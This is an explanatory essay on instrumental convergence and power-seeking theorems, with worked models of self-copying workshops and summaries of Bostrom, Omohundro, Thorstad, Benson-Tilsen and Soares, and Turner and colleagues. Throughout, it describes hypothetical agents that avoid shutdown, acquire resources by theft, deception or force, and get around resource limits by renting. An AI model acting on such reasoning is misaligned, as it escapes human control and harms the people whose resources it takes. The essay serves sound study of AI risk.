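# Why a capable AI agent might acquire resources, companies, factories and robots as a means to its goals

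## The claim and the terms needed to state it

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals would share many intermediate aims, such as gathering resources. Philosophers and computer scientists who study AI risk use it to make predictions about very capable AI systems without knowing what goals those systems will have.

In the standard illustration, a company tells such a system to make a billion paperclips and gives it a few thousand dollars. The system could spend the money on wire and start bending it, but if it plans well, it will probably work out that the money buys far too little wire and that a factory makes paperclips much faster than a workbench does. So it first raises money, perhaps by selling software online. Then it leases a building, orders machines and hires people to run them, and for months it makes no paperclips. The company never asked it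 to raise money or lease a building. The system does both because they help it make paperclips, and if the order had been for a billion umbrellas, the first few months might have looked much the same.

### Agents, goals and resources

The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defines an artificial agent, very roughly, as an AI system that has goals in the external world and beliefs about that world, and that does whatever it believes will best achieve the goals. A language model by itself barely qualifies, in his view. But programmers can build software around one so that a user supplies an objective, the model drafts a plan, and the software carries out the plan and revises it as results come in. That combination is a language-model agent, and it does behave like an agent in Tarsney's sense. (To say that an agent "wants" something is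 shorthand for how it selects actions. The word implies nothing about feelings.)

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants only because it helps with something else. For the system in the example, paperclips are the final goal, while the money, the lease and the machines are instrumental. The same thing can be a final goal for one agent and an instrumental goal for another. A miser wants money for its own sake, while most people want it for what it buys. Similarly, humans seem to value their own survival at least partly for its own sake. An artificial agent might not value survival this way and still have a reason to keep running, because it can't make paperclips if it stops.

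Resources are things an agent can use for many different ends, such as money, energy, materials, computing power and labour. Productive capacity is a narrower category, durable equipment for making things, such as factories, robots and data centres. A machine that bends wire into paperclips is productive capacity because it remains after the wire, a resource, has been used up. Some capacity can also make more capacity, as when a machine shop makes parts for another machine shop. This gives an agent a reason to expand its capacity before making the goods it ultimately wants.

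Much of the literature discusses "power" rather than the money and machines of the paperclip example, but the two are closely related. Tarsney treats resources, information and improvements to an agent's own thinking as ways of increasing its power to achieve its goals, so most of the proposed instrumental goals count as ways of gaining power.

One more term does a lot of work in the formal arguments. An expected-utility maximiser is an agent that ranks outcomes by a number, called utility, and picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average. If $u(o)$ is the utility of outcome $o$, and $P(o \mid a)$ is the probability the agent gives to that outcome when it takes action $a$, then the agent chooses the action that makes

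$$EU(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,u(o)$$

as large as possible. To see how instrumental goals come out of this, let utility be 1 if the billion paperclips exist by the deadline and 0 if they don't. Say the agent thinks that bending wire straight away has a 5% chance of success, and that raising money first has a 60% chance. The expected utilities are 0.05 and 0.60, so it raises money. Nothing in the utility function refers to money, and an outcome in which the agent owns every dollar in the world but has made no paperclips still scores zero.

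The definition allows any ranking of outcomes, so the agent can value anything. Tarsney points out that the definition is an assumption about how the agent reasons from ends to means. He calls this assumption substantive, and real systems may not satisfy it.

### From Minsky to Bostrom

People usually credit the earliest version of the idea to Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory. In it, a machine assigned to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed, takes over the world's computers to do so. The example shows that a goal can call for a great deal of hardware even when the result, here a proof, isn't a physical thing. But *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, a short reference entry on the Alignment Forum, traces the idea only "possibly" to Minsky, and gives a more drastic version in which the machine converts all the matter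 in the solar system into computing hardware and exterminates humanity in the process. Minsky (1984) did publish the broader worry in his afterword to Vernor Vinge's novella *True Names*. He expected people to stop describing procedures to computers and start stating intentions, and he warned that the wider the choice of methods people leave to a servant, the more they expose themselves to accidents.

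The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the paperclip example famous in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He defines superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. He argues that such an intellect need not have humanlike motives, and that its sole goal could be as arbitrary as manufacturing as many paperclips as possible. Later in the paper, he imagines a well-meaning team of programmers who make a big mistake in designing the goal system and end up with that machine. It transforms first the earth and then growing portions of space into "paperclip manufacturing facilities", though many people remember the story as one in which the world turns into paperclips. Bostrom does not argue in the paper that agents with other goals would build on the same scale.

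The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show a set of "drives", which he defined as tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". They include improving oneself, protecting one's goals from modification, protecting oneself from harm, and acquiring resources and using them efficiently. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of his March 2008 conference presentation, Omohundro (2009) used the example of a chess robot. He said that unless its designers are very careful, the robot will resist anyone who tries to unplug it, break into other machines to copy itself, and try to steal resources. The resources he meant were space, time, matter and free energy (energy available to do work), and he included them because an agent with more of them can do better at almost all goals. He didn't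 think it mattered whether engineers built the system from neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms.

Omohundro also argued that advanced systems would come to resemble expected-utility maximisers. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis can travel in circles, using time and energy on every leg, without ever ending up better off by their own standards. Competitors have an incentive to find and exploit such inconsistencies. He thought a system that can inspect and rewrite itself would look for them before competitors did, and remove them wherever the repair takes little enough effort. He then relied on a theorem from economics, according to which an agent must behave as if it maximises expected utility or else be vulnerable to such losses. Tarsney uses the same model of an agent because it is the standard assumption in the field, but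 he is sceptical of arguments of this sort for it.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the thesis its name. He credited Omohundro with pioneering the topic but thought the word "drive" misleading, because it suggests a psychological urge that willpower might sometimes resist. We wouldn't normally say that a typical person has a drive to fill in a tax return. People file their taxes because not filing causes trouble that gets in the way of nearly everything else they want. Bostrom similarly thought that an AI system would seek resources because it had concluded they were useful for its goals, not because it craved them.

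Bostrom paired this with his orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. A highly intelligent agent might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or calculating the decimals of pi. The orthogonality thesis alone therefore gives little basis for predicting an agent's behaviour, but instrumental convergence makes some prediction possible. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow describes Bostrom's position as humble about a superintelligence's ends but less humble about its means. Bostrom listed five kinds of convergent goal: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, better thinking, better technology, and resources.

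The thesis can apply even to a goal that looks small, he argued, if the agent is an expected-utility maximiser. Suppose the agent's goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips, and it is 99% sure that it has made 32 that meet the specification. Another round of inspection might bring that to 99.9%, which raises expected utility from 0.99 to 0.999. The gain is tiny, and the next round will add even less. The argument depends heavily on two conditions, that inspecting sacrifices nothing the agent cares about and that no other action has a higher expected utility. If both hold, the agent keeps inspecting and keeps acquiring the resources that inspection requires.

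Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the thesis to many more readers. In a post for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that year, John Danaher explained the thesis and made a fairly modest claim for it, that it makes the future behaviour of such systems "slightly more predictable" from a human point of view.

### Three claims under one name

Most later writers quote or adapt Bostrom's 2012 formulation. He counted an instrumental value as convergent if attaining it would improve an agent's chances of success across a broad range of final goals and circumstances, "implying that these instrumental values are likely to be pursued" by many intelligent agents.

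Bostrom's sentence makes two claims, linked by the word "implying". The first is about what would help, and the second is a prediction about what agents will do. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad separates the two and adds a claim about degree, which Bostrom's sentence does not contain.

The usefulness claim, which Thorstad calls Goal Realization, is that some things would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. The pursuit claim (his Goal Pursuit) is that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to seek those things. This second claim is about agents rather than goals, and an agent can have several goals at once and be unwilling to sacrifice all the others to one. The catastrophe claim (Catastrophic Goal Pursuit) is that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to seek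 those things to a degree that would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity if they succeeded.

Thorstad uses money as an example. Money would help him and nearly everyone else with many of their goals, so the usefulness claim holds for it. Most people, including Thorstad, also seek money at least sometimes. But he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and the welfare of other people. Very few people seek total and permanent control over everyone else. Thorstad thinks this is because most people find the prospect unappealing, and not only because they would be unlikely to succeed.

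In terms of expected utility, the bank robber and the employee differ in how they value outcomes that involve theft. Suppose the earlier agent, which has a 60% chance of making its billion paperclips if it raises money honestly, would have a 90% chance if it stole the money. If its utility function counts only paperclips, it steals, because 0.90 is more than 0.60. If the function also subtracts 0.5 for any outcome that involves theft, stealing has an expected utility of only 0.40, so the agent earns the money instead. Money is equally useful to both agents and both pursue it, but only the first steals to get it.

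The same is true of the plant. An agent that leases a building, pays its suppliers and stops at a billion paperclips supports the usefulness claim and is one example of what the pursuit claim predicts, but it falls far short of what the catastrophe claim describes. To fit that claim, it would have to keep acquiring resources until people permanently lost control of their future, or acquire them in a way that had the same effect.

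Writers do not always distinguish these claims, and they use the name "instrumental convergence" for more than one of them. Thorstad cites several recent definitions, including those by Adam Bales and colleagues and by Leonard Dung, that state only the usefulness claim. He maintains that the argument that AI systems might permanently disempower humanity needs the catastrophe claim, and he doubts that the leading defences of instrumental convergence establish that claim.

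None of the three claims requires an agent to desire power for its own sake or to bear anyone ill will. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) gave the example of an agent whose goal is to play good chess. It will play no chess once somebody turns it off, so it should try to stay on. Bostrom's pi-calculating agent is equally indifferent to people, and it might cooperate with them for as long as it expects cooperation to yield more digits. If it came to expect more digits from a world without people, he wrote, its behaviour would change at once, while its final goal stayed the same.

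## Why an agent would build capacity before pursuing its goal directly

The system in the paperclip example makes no paperclips for months. The informal argument for this delay is that resources are useful for almost any goal and that some capacity can be used to build more. Capacity added early therefore has more time to multiply, and the agent can eventually gain many times what it lost by waiting.

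### From resources to factories

Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, described rational agents as "devices for converting resources into expected utility". A wealth-seeking agent turns matter and energy into money, and an altruistic one tries to turn them into world peace. Either agent would benefit from acquiring resources and using them efficiently.

The drives to acquire resources and to improve efficiency both favour acting early. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) explains that an agent that acquires something sooner can use it for longer, and may also get it before a competitor does. An improvement in efficiency takes effort once, when the agent discovers and installs it, and then benefits the agent for as long as it operates. Similarly, a machine that arrives in December costs as much as one that arrives in January, but works for only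 a few weeks of that year.

Bostrom made a similar case for better technology, which at its simplest is a more efficient way of turning inputs into outputs the agent values. An agent whose goal requires physical construction has a reason to want engineering that builds more kinds of things, faster and more reliably, with cheaper materials and less energy. But Bostrom also noted that new technology has drawbacks, such as the work of learning to use it and fitting it together with the agent's existing equipment. These drawbacks sometimes make the old method better.

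An agent that wants one chair has little use for a furniture factory. Arbital's *Convergent instrumental strategies*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, describes when an agent would want a factory. The agent would use some resource repetitively and would gain from having a separate installation prepare the resource for that use. Making a billion paperclips meets both conditions, because it means cutting and bending wire the same way a billion times, and a machine built only for that is much better at it than general-purpose pliers.

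Arbital adds conditions for building a general factory, one that makes many different things. Either the products share manufacturing steps, or the equipment costs so much that several products have to share it, even if the shared plant does each job a little worse. As an example of the second condition, suppose that a dedicated plant for either of two products costs \$10 million and makes units for \$1.00 each, while one general plant costs \$12 million and makes both products for \$1.05 each. The general plant costs \$8 million less to build than the two dedicated plants, but each unit costs five cents more to make. An agent that wants equal numbers of both products should build the general plant if it needs fewer than 80 million of each, and the two dedicated plants if it needs more.

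The argument for convergence depends more on general-purpose factories than on dedicated ones. An agent that wants umbrellas has no use for a paperclip machine, but it and an agent that wants paperclips could both use a power supply and a plant that cuts and shapes metal. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* gives the example of someone who finds a superconducting cable built by aliens. The person can't tell what the aliens were ultimately trying to do, but could still make sense of the cable, because a great many goals require moving energy from one place to another.

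### A workshop that can copy itself

A small example shows when building first pays and how much. The numbers are invented for illustration.

An agent owns one workshop. Each day, the workshop can either make one unit of some product or work on a copy of itself. Copies are as good as the original and can copy themselves in turn. If every workshop does nothing but copy, the number of workshops doubles every 60 days, which gives a growth rate of

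$$g = \frac{\ln 2}{60} \approx 0.01155 \text{ per day.}$$

After $s$ days of building, the agent has $e^{gs}$ workshops. (The model allows fractions of a workshop.)

Economists have long studied problems of this kind. Lecture notes from the University of British Columbia (2021) describe an economy in which capital is the only input and people can either consume the output or invest it. In *Optimal Investment Policy*, Dobell and Ho (1967) solved a more complicated investment problem with control theory, the mathematics of steering a system over time. The workshop problem is simpler and can be solved with only a derivative.

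Suppose the agent wants as many units as possible by day $T$. It builds for $s$ days and then makes units for the remaining $T - s$ days, so its total output is

$$Q(s) = e^{gs}(T - s), \qquad \frac{dQ}{ds} = e^{gs}\,[\,g(T-s) - 1\,].$$

The derivative is positive while more than $1/g$ days (about 87) remain. The agent should therefore build until about 87 days before the deadline and then switch every workshop to making units.

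The rule makes sense if we look at one workshop on one day. If the workshop spends the day copying instead of making product, the agent gives up one unit and gains 0.01155 of a workshop, which can make 0.01155 units a day until the deadline. That adds up to at least 2.3 units if 200 days are left, but less than 0.6 if only 50 are left. A workshop built later has less time to produce, so once making units is the better choice it remains the better choice, and the agent switches only once.

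With a deadline of 365 days, the agent builds workshops for 278 days, ends up with about 25, and makes about 2,160 units in the last 87 days. If it had made units from the first day without building, it would have made 365. A visitor after nine months would find more than 20 workshops and no finished units. With a deadline of 80 days, the agent should build nothing, because it can make 80 units directly. If it first spent 60 days doubling its workshops, it would have only 20 days left and would make 40 units.

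Now suppose the agent wants a fixed number of units, $N$, as soon as possible. Building for $s$ days and then producing takes

$$t(s) = s + N e^{-gs}$$

days in total. The derivative, $1 - gNe^{-gs}$, is zero when $e^{gs} = gN$, which means that the agent should build until it has $gN$ workshops. If $gN$ is less than 1, it already has enough. Building pays only when $N$ is greater than $1/g$, or about 87 units, and the shortest possible time is then

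$$t = \frac{\ln(gN) + 1}{g}.$$

| Goal | Days spent building | Days spent producing | Result | Result with no building |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As many units as possible in 365 days | 278 | 87 | 2,160 units | 365 units |
| As many units as possible in 80 days | 0 | 80 | 80 units | 80 units |
| 50 units as soon as possible | 0 | 50 | 50 days | 50 days |
| 1,000 units as soon as possible | 212 | 87 | 298 days | 1,000 days |
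| 1 billion units as soon as possible | 1,408 | 87 | about 4 years | about 2.7 million years |

Making a target ten times larger adds only about 200 days, all of them spent building, so the pursuit of a very large goal can look like a factory-building project for most of its duration. In the last row, the agent builds more than 11 million workshops, but a real agent would run short of land, steel or workers long before it had that many. The model makes building look better than it is because it ignores these limits, leaves out wear, and assumes that the millionth copy takes no longer than the first.

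### What robots and computers add

Workers are an especially important limit. Suppose each workshop needs one person to run it and the agent can find only five people. It builds for 139 days, until it has five workshops, and then stops because nobody could run a sixth. Over the year it makes about 1,130 units instead of 2,160.

Robots that could do this work would remove that limit. If the workshops can also make the robots, the agent can produce its own labour and no longer has to find people, pay them or persuade them to stay. Like a general factory, a robot that can carry, assemble and repair is also useful for many goals. Robots that do only some of the work help less. If they do nine tenths of it, five people can run 50 workshops, but the agent then needs more people to expand further.

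Bostrom gave an extreme example of this: von Neumann probes, which are automatic spaceships that repair and copy themselves. An agent would only need to build and launch one successful probe, and its descendants could then gradually spread through much of the observable universe, assuming that nobody else lives there. He argued that because this would take so little initial investment, expansion could be worthwhile even if the agent placed very little value on the extra resources. But he said an agent without such technology may often find that investing in more resources isn't worthwhile.

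More computers can let an artificial agent think faster, work on several problems at once or consider more plans before it picks one. This can help with goals that need no factory, such as proving a theorem, and it can also speed up the building of factories. If the agent finds a design that cuts the doubling time from 60 days to 50, its best output over the year rises from about 2,160 units to about 4,180. Even if it had to leave its workshop idle for the first 47 days while it worked on the design, it would still produce slightly more than without it. With an 80-day deadline, the same design would add less than half a unit, so leaving the workshop idle for even one day to work on it would reduce total output.

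An agent that can buy factories, robots and computers has to decide how much of each to get. Omohundro proposed a "resource balance principle" for such decisions and illustrated it with the human body. If a slightly larger heart would do more good than slightly larger lungs, the heart should get some of the lungs' space, until a little more of either would help equally. In the same way, an agent whose robots are idle for lack of designs should spend its next dollar on computing rather than on more robots.

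### Large, distant, open-ended and uncertain goals

As a rough guide from the workshop example, an agent has more reason to build capacity first when its target is large or its deadline is distant, because the new capacity then has time to make up for the resources used to build it. An agent with a few hours to book a flight has no use for a data centre that takes two years to build. The reason to build capacity is even stronger for open-ended goals, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible, because no number of digits is enough. In his 2007 talk, Omohundro imagined engineers who build a chess machine and find that it wants to build a spaceship. He said that most resources are in space, and that this matters especially to a system with a very long time horizon.

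An agent can also have reason to build capacity first when it is uncertain about its goal. Suppose it knows that an order will arrive in 120 days but doesn't know what the customer will ask for. If it makes paperclips in the meantime, they may be useless. If it builds three more workshops like the one it has, it can fill the order in a quarter of the time. This only works if the workshops can make whatever the customer wants, so the agent has a reason to prefer general-purpose equipment even where specialised equipment would be more efficient.

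Uncertainty about survival often works the other way. Suppose that on any given day there is a constant chance $h$ that the agent loses all its workshops, perhaps to a fire or a lawsuit, and keeps only the units it has already made. There is no deadline, and the agent wants to maximise its expected number of units. The chance that the workshops still exist on day $t$ is about $e^{-ht}$. If the agent builds for $s$ days and makes units from then on, its expected output is

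$$E(s) = e^{gs}\int_s^\infty e^{-ht}\,dt = \frac{e^{(g-h)s}}{h}.$$

When $h$ is greater than $g$, the expected number of units falls with every day of building, so the agent should start making units immediately. It rises with every day of building when $h$ is less than $g$. With a 2% daily chance of loss, for example, the agent expects 50 units if it starts at once and fewer if it waits. With a 0.5% chance, it expects 200 units if it starts at once and about 2,190 if it builds for a year first. But it has only about a 16% chance of keeping its workshops through that year, so it usually ends up with nothing. The average is high only because the agent makes so many units in the few cases where it keeps them.

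The formula also has an awkward consequence. When $h$ is less than $g$ and nothing ever limits growth, waiting another day is always better, and an agent that follows this advice every day never makes anything. A deadline solves the problem. With both a deadline and a risk of loss, the agent should switch to making units when

$$\frac{1}{h}\ln\frac{g}{g-h}$$

days remain. If $h$ is half of $g$, this is 120 days instead of 87. The closer $h$ gets to $g$, the earlier the agent should switch, and if $h$ is equal to $g$ or greater, it shouldn't build at all.

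These results assume that each unit has value even if the agent makes no more. If the agent needs 1,000 units and 999 are worth nothing to it, it succeeds only if the workshops survive until the last unit is finished, so it should finish as soon as it can. With a 0.1% chance each day of losing the workshops, it has about a 37% chance of success if it makes the units directly over 1,000 days, and about a 74% chance if it builds more workshops first and finishes in 298 days. In this case the risk of loss is a reason to build first, however high the risk is.

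The formula for $E(s)$ also covers an agent that is perfectly safe but impatient. If the agent values each unit less the later it arrives, we can read $h$ as its discount rate, and it should build only if its workshops multiply at a rate higher than $h$. Bostrom agreed that a very high discount rate could lead a superintelligence to leave a technology undeveloped, but he pointed out that discounting wouldn't make an agent that is already expanding stop later. The agent heavily discounts what a probe launched 100 million years from now would gather, but it discounts the resources used to launch it by the same factor. Similarly, if there is no deadline and copying a workshop is worthwhile on day 1, it is just as worthwhile on day 1,000.

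### Modest goals and agents that settle for enough

Bostrom argues that even an agent with a small goal could be a cause for concern, because an expected-utility maximiser can always try to become more certain that it has succeeded. His example is an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. Similarly, an agent that wants 50 units, which is below the threshold of 87, can make them in 50 days without building anything first, but it might still build capacity to make sure it has succeeded.

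This reply has force when the agent has time to spare. Suppose the agent with the workshop must have 50 good units on day 365 and cares about nothing else. It finishes on day 50, leaving its workshop idle for 315 days. It can copy the workshop in that time without giving up anything it values, and the second workshop could inspect the units or make spares. The benefit may be tiny, but the agent has no better use for the time. Bostrom extended the point to a superintelligence that cares only about what happens on its home planet. It would still have a reason to gather resources from elsewhere, which it could use to defend the planet and calculate better ways of running it. He thought this could continue indefinitely even with steeply declining returns, since each addition would also keep getting easier to make.

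However, even a small penalty for building extra capacity can make this reply fail. Suppose the utility function subtracts 0.001 for every round of inspection. If the first round raises the agent's confidence from 99% to 99.9%, it adds 0.009 to expected utility before the penalty, so it is worth doing. If the agent expects a second round to remove nine tenths of the remaining doubt, that round would add only 0.0009, so the agent stops. In practice, the difficulty is that somebody has to put the penalty into the utility function, and it has to cover every kind of activity they want to limit. Extra capacity may also be hard to get because other agents already hold the resources and defend them. Bostrom accepted that competition complicates the argument in ways he didn't fully understand.

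More capacity doesn't always bring more certainty, either. Suppose the agent wants its 50 units as soon as possible and has a 0.1% chance each day of losing everything before it finishes. Making them directly takes 50 days and succeeds about 95% of the time. Doubling the workshop first extends the job to 85 days and lowers the chance of success to about 92%, so an agent that wants to be certain has a reason to make the units directly. For small goals, Bostrom's reply is more convincing about what an agent might do after it finishes than about what it would do first.

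The reply also assumes that the agent maximises. A satisficer is an agent that accepts any plan it considers good enough, for example one with at least a 95% chance of success. Once it is 99% sure that it has its 32 paperclips, it has no reason to check again. But it may still need to build. If it needs 1,000 units within a year, making them directly yields only 365, so every plan that succeeds includes some building. It could get by with about 123 days of building and just over four workshops, far fewer than the 25 that the maximiser builds in the same year. But a plan with 25 workshops is also good enough, and a satisficer doesn't by definition prefer the smaller plan, so its choice depends on which plans it considers first.

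Designers could also limit an agent's resources directly. Omohundro suggested goals with built-in limits on resource use, but expected that such systems would still have an incentive to acquire more if they could. A limit can also fail because of how it is worded. An agent that may own only five workshops but would benefit from a sixth has a reason to rent one.

### Ways of getting capacity

Renting is only one of the alternatives to building. They matter because the workshop's formulas describe an agent that can add capacity only by making it. With an 80-day deadline, that agent should build nothing, but if it could rent nine more workshops on the first day, it would make 800 units instead of 80, less whatever it paid in rent. A short deadline therefore rules out slow ways of getting capacity and leaves the fast ones open. The main ways are these:

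- Build it. This needs few counterparties but takes time, and growth can be no faster than the existing capacity allows.
- Buy it. The agent gets working equipment quickly, but needs money first, so earning money becomes an instrumental goal of its own.
- Rent it. This suits a short job, or one where the agent isn't sure how long it will need the equipment. Computing power is an obvious candidate, since cloud companies already rent it out by the hour.
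- Borrow, either the equipment or the money to buy it. If the agent borrows a second workshop on the first day, it has twice as many workshops on every later day. This pays as long as the debt grows more slowly than the workshops do, which in the example means interest below about 1.2% a day.
- Trade for it, by offering goods or services that somebody else wants more than the equipment.
- Persuade people to provide it, as a charity does when it asks for donations. The agent might make an honest case for its project or it might deceive people.
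- Take it, by theft, hacking or force.

Omohundro wrote that agents would be motivated to get resources from others through trade, manipulation, theft, domination and murder. Even his chess robot could use money for chess books and tutors, which would give it a reason to rob banks. He also expected systems to look for new ways to use available resources, such as solar and fusion energy, which need not deprive anyone else.

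Human firms also have to decide whether to own equipment or pay to use it, depending on prices, contracts and how long they expect to need it. If theft is an option, the choice also depends on the risk of getting caught and, as with the agent that could steal its starting money, on any weight the agent gives to not stealing. The workshop formulas include neither of these two factors.

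## What the mathematical theorems prove about resources and power

Every agent in the workshop example wants units of some product, so the example can't show for how many other goals building first would also be useful. Several researchers have tried to prove more general results. One early model describes resources in detail but takes the agent's goal as given. Later theorems cover a huge range of possible goals, but most of these theorems are about keeping options open rather than money or machines.

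### Drawing on regions the agent doesn't care about

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) divide a universe into regions, which we can think of as a factory site, a mine and a forest. At each step, the agent picks an action for every region and decides which of its resources to use there. Having the right resources makes more actions available, and an action can use resources up or produce new ones. Technology counts as a resource too. A smelter, for example, makes it possible to turn ore into steel. The agent knows exactly what every action will do. It assigns a utility to the final state of each region and picks the strategy that gives the highest sum of these utilities.

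The theorems rely on what the paper calls a "cheap lunch", a strategy within one region that may need some resources to start but returns all of them and at some point yields extra. Building solar panels is an example, because the panels take energy to make and later collect more than that. Suppose the agent is indifferent to a region, meaning that nothing that happens there changes its utility. If a cheap lunch in that region would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without the region's resources, then every optimal strategy includes some action that produces resources in that region.

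A further theorem covers agents that care about the region but would gain more from using its resources than they could lose from damage to it. Suppose an agent can make 100 paperclips without touching a forest, or 140 if it burns the wood for power. Each paperclip is worth 1 to the agent, and the difference between the best and worst states of the forest is worth 30. The agent burns the wood, because it gains 40 from the extra paperclips and loses at most 30 from damage to the forest. If the difference were worth 50, the theorem would no longer apply, and the agent might or might not burn the wood.

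The theorems don't establish how destructive the agent's actions in the region would be, since putting solar panels on an unused roof also produces resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use a toy world made of bits to argue that the actions could be destructive. Each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also use a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. Its utility is the number of 1s, with a separate weight for each region.

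Suppose the agent's own region starts as 000 and has a weight of 1, and people live in another region that starts as 110, the pattern they prefer. If the agent leaves the people's region alone, it has to burn one of its own bits to set another, and it ends up with a single 1. If it burns all three of their bits, it ends up with three 1s. An agent that gives their region no weight therefore burns everything there. If the weight is raised to 2, the agent no longer burns their bits, but it burns one of its own and uses the energy to turn their 110 into 111. To leave them alone, it would need a utility function that favours the pattern 110 rather than the number of 1s in their region.

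Benson-Tilsen and Soares also used the model to answer the physicist Frank Tipler, who had suggested that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. In the model, an agent that can mine asteroids still gains by using the Earth as well, unless doing so takes more resources than it yields. They doubted that it would, because each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds about another 100 million joules in living matter. They gave a similar answer to people who expect advanced systems to trade with us, which is that the agent in the model trades only while trading brings in more than taking would.

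The model's assumptions favor the agent in several ways. Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that no real system can compute the best strategy, and that their agent stands outside its environment, which makes damage to the agent awkward to represent. They can include other agents only by assuming that the modeled agent can predict what the others will do. There is also no penalty for taking longer, because only the final state counts and the agent decides when to stop. It therefore never has to choose between building and producing, as the workshop's owner does.

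Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, finds the results plausible but not very surprising. He argues that we already knew an agent with no concern for people would treat them badly, just as he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them every morning. He also objects that somebody has to choose the weights. If the designers give the human region a large weight, the theorems imply that the agent will move resources into it. The 110 example partly answers this objection, since a large weight on the wrong feature still produces the wrong result, but it doesn't show that designers would pick the wrong feature. The theorems take the utility function as given and contain no probabilities over goals, so they don't show which utility function training would produce.

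### Counting over possible goals

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses a standard model from reinforcement learning, called a Markov decision process, to draw conclusions about agents whose goals we don't know. The model consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probabilities that each action leads to other states. A reward function assigns a number to each state. The agent collects the reward of every state it visits, and a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now counts for $\gamma^t$ of its full amount, where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much discounted reward as possible.

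In this model, the power of a state is roughly how well an agent starting there could do on average, if we don't know what it is rewarded for. Write $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ for the most discounted reward an agent can collect from state $s$ under reward function $R$. Then

$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right],$$

where the average runs over some distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent has no control over the state it is already in, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

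Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has been shut down stays in one state forever and gets that state's reward, which averages 1/2, so its power is 1/2. An agent that can choose between staying in that state and moving to one other for good can take the better of two random numbers, which averages 2/3. With ten such states to choose from, its power is 10/11. The second state adds about 0.17 to its power and the tenth adds less than 0.01. So even if more options always help, an agent that already has many has little reason, by this measure, to put much effort into getting one more.

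The main theorems are based on counting reward functions. Suppose an agent can keep its workshop, which leads to one outcome, or gain a factory, which lets it choose between two others. It stays permanently in the outcome it reaches, and it is patient enough that only this final outcome matters. The outcomes have rewards of 10, 5 and 0, but we don't know which outcome has which reward.

| Reward for keeping the workshop | Rewards for the two factory outcomes | Better choice |
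| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 5 and 0 | Workshop |
| 10 | 0 and 5 | Workshop |
| 5 | 10 and 0 | Factory |
| 5 | 0 and 10 | Factory |
| 0 | 10 and 5 | Factory |
| 0 | 5 and 10 | Factory |

The factory leads to the best outcome in four of the six cases. It also gives more power, because the best reward available there averages about 8.3, compared with 5 at the workshop. If the factory led to nine outcomes and the workshop to one, the factory would lead to the best outcome nine times in ten.

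Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. They take any reward function and list all the ways of reassigning its numbers to different states. They call an action optimal for "most" reward functions if it does better than the alternative under at least as many of these reassignments as it does worse. They prove that an action meets this condition whenever the options it leads to include a relabelled copy of the options the alternative leads to, provided the agent can't reach those states by another route. A shut-down agent has only one option left, so for a patient agent, avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions.

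"Most" is weaker here than it sounds, because it allows a tie. An action can also give more power and still be the worse choice. Turner and colleagues show this with an example in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. This happens because power is an average over reward functions, so an action that is slightly worse for most of them but far better for a few can have the higher average.

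The table also leaves out what an agent gives up to get the factory. If it gives up 6, an agent that would get 5 from the workshop no longer chooses the factory, which now yields only 4 (10 minus 6). Only the agents that would get nothing from the workshop still choose the factory, so the share drops from two in three to one in three. Agents tend to choose the larger set of options when what they give up to get it is small compared with the differences in value between outcomes.

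### What the count leaves open

None of the theorems by Turner and colleagues involves money, materials or machines. I called one of the actions "gaining a factory", but the mathematics would be the same if I had called it "walking into the room with two doors". Turner and colleagues do conjecture that patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment", but they present this as an extrapolation and say they do not yet understand formally when power-seeking disempowers others.

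Thorstad calls this problem premise shifting. He argues that avoiding shutdown may make an existing threat harder to stop, but doesn't show that the agent was already trying to disempower anyone. He adds that power in the theorems' sense is only a good position from which to pursue one's goals, and an agent could want that position in order to save the whales. A defender can reply that the off switch is one of the main safeguards people have, so a tendency to avoid it matters whatever the agent's goal is. That is a good reason to care about the theorem, but it doesn't show that an agent that keeps its options open will also gather resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares do model resources, but they don't count how many goals would lead an agent to gather them, so the two results can't simply be combined.

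Thorstad uses his Dreamland example to challenge the counting itself. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states that the agent can move between but never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, its options include a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and the theorem then implies that most reward functions favour entering Dreamland. If we accept this, we can make agents safe by giving them a large enough Dreamland. If we instead say that a sophisticated agent would regard all of Dreamland as much the same, we are making an assumption about what the agent values rather than counting states.

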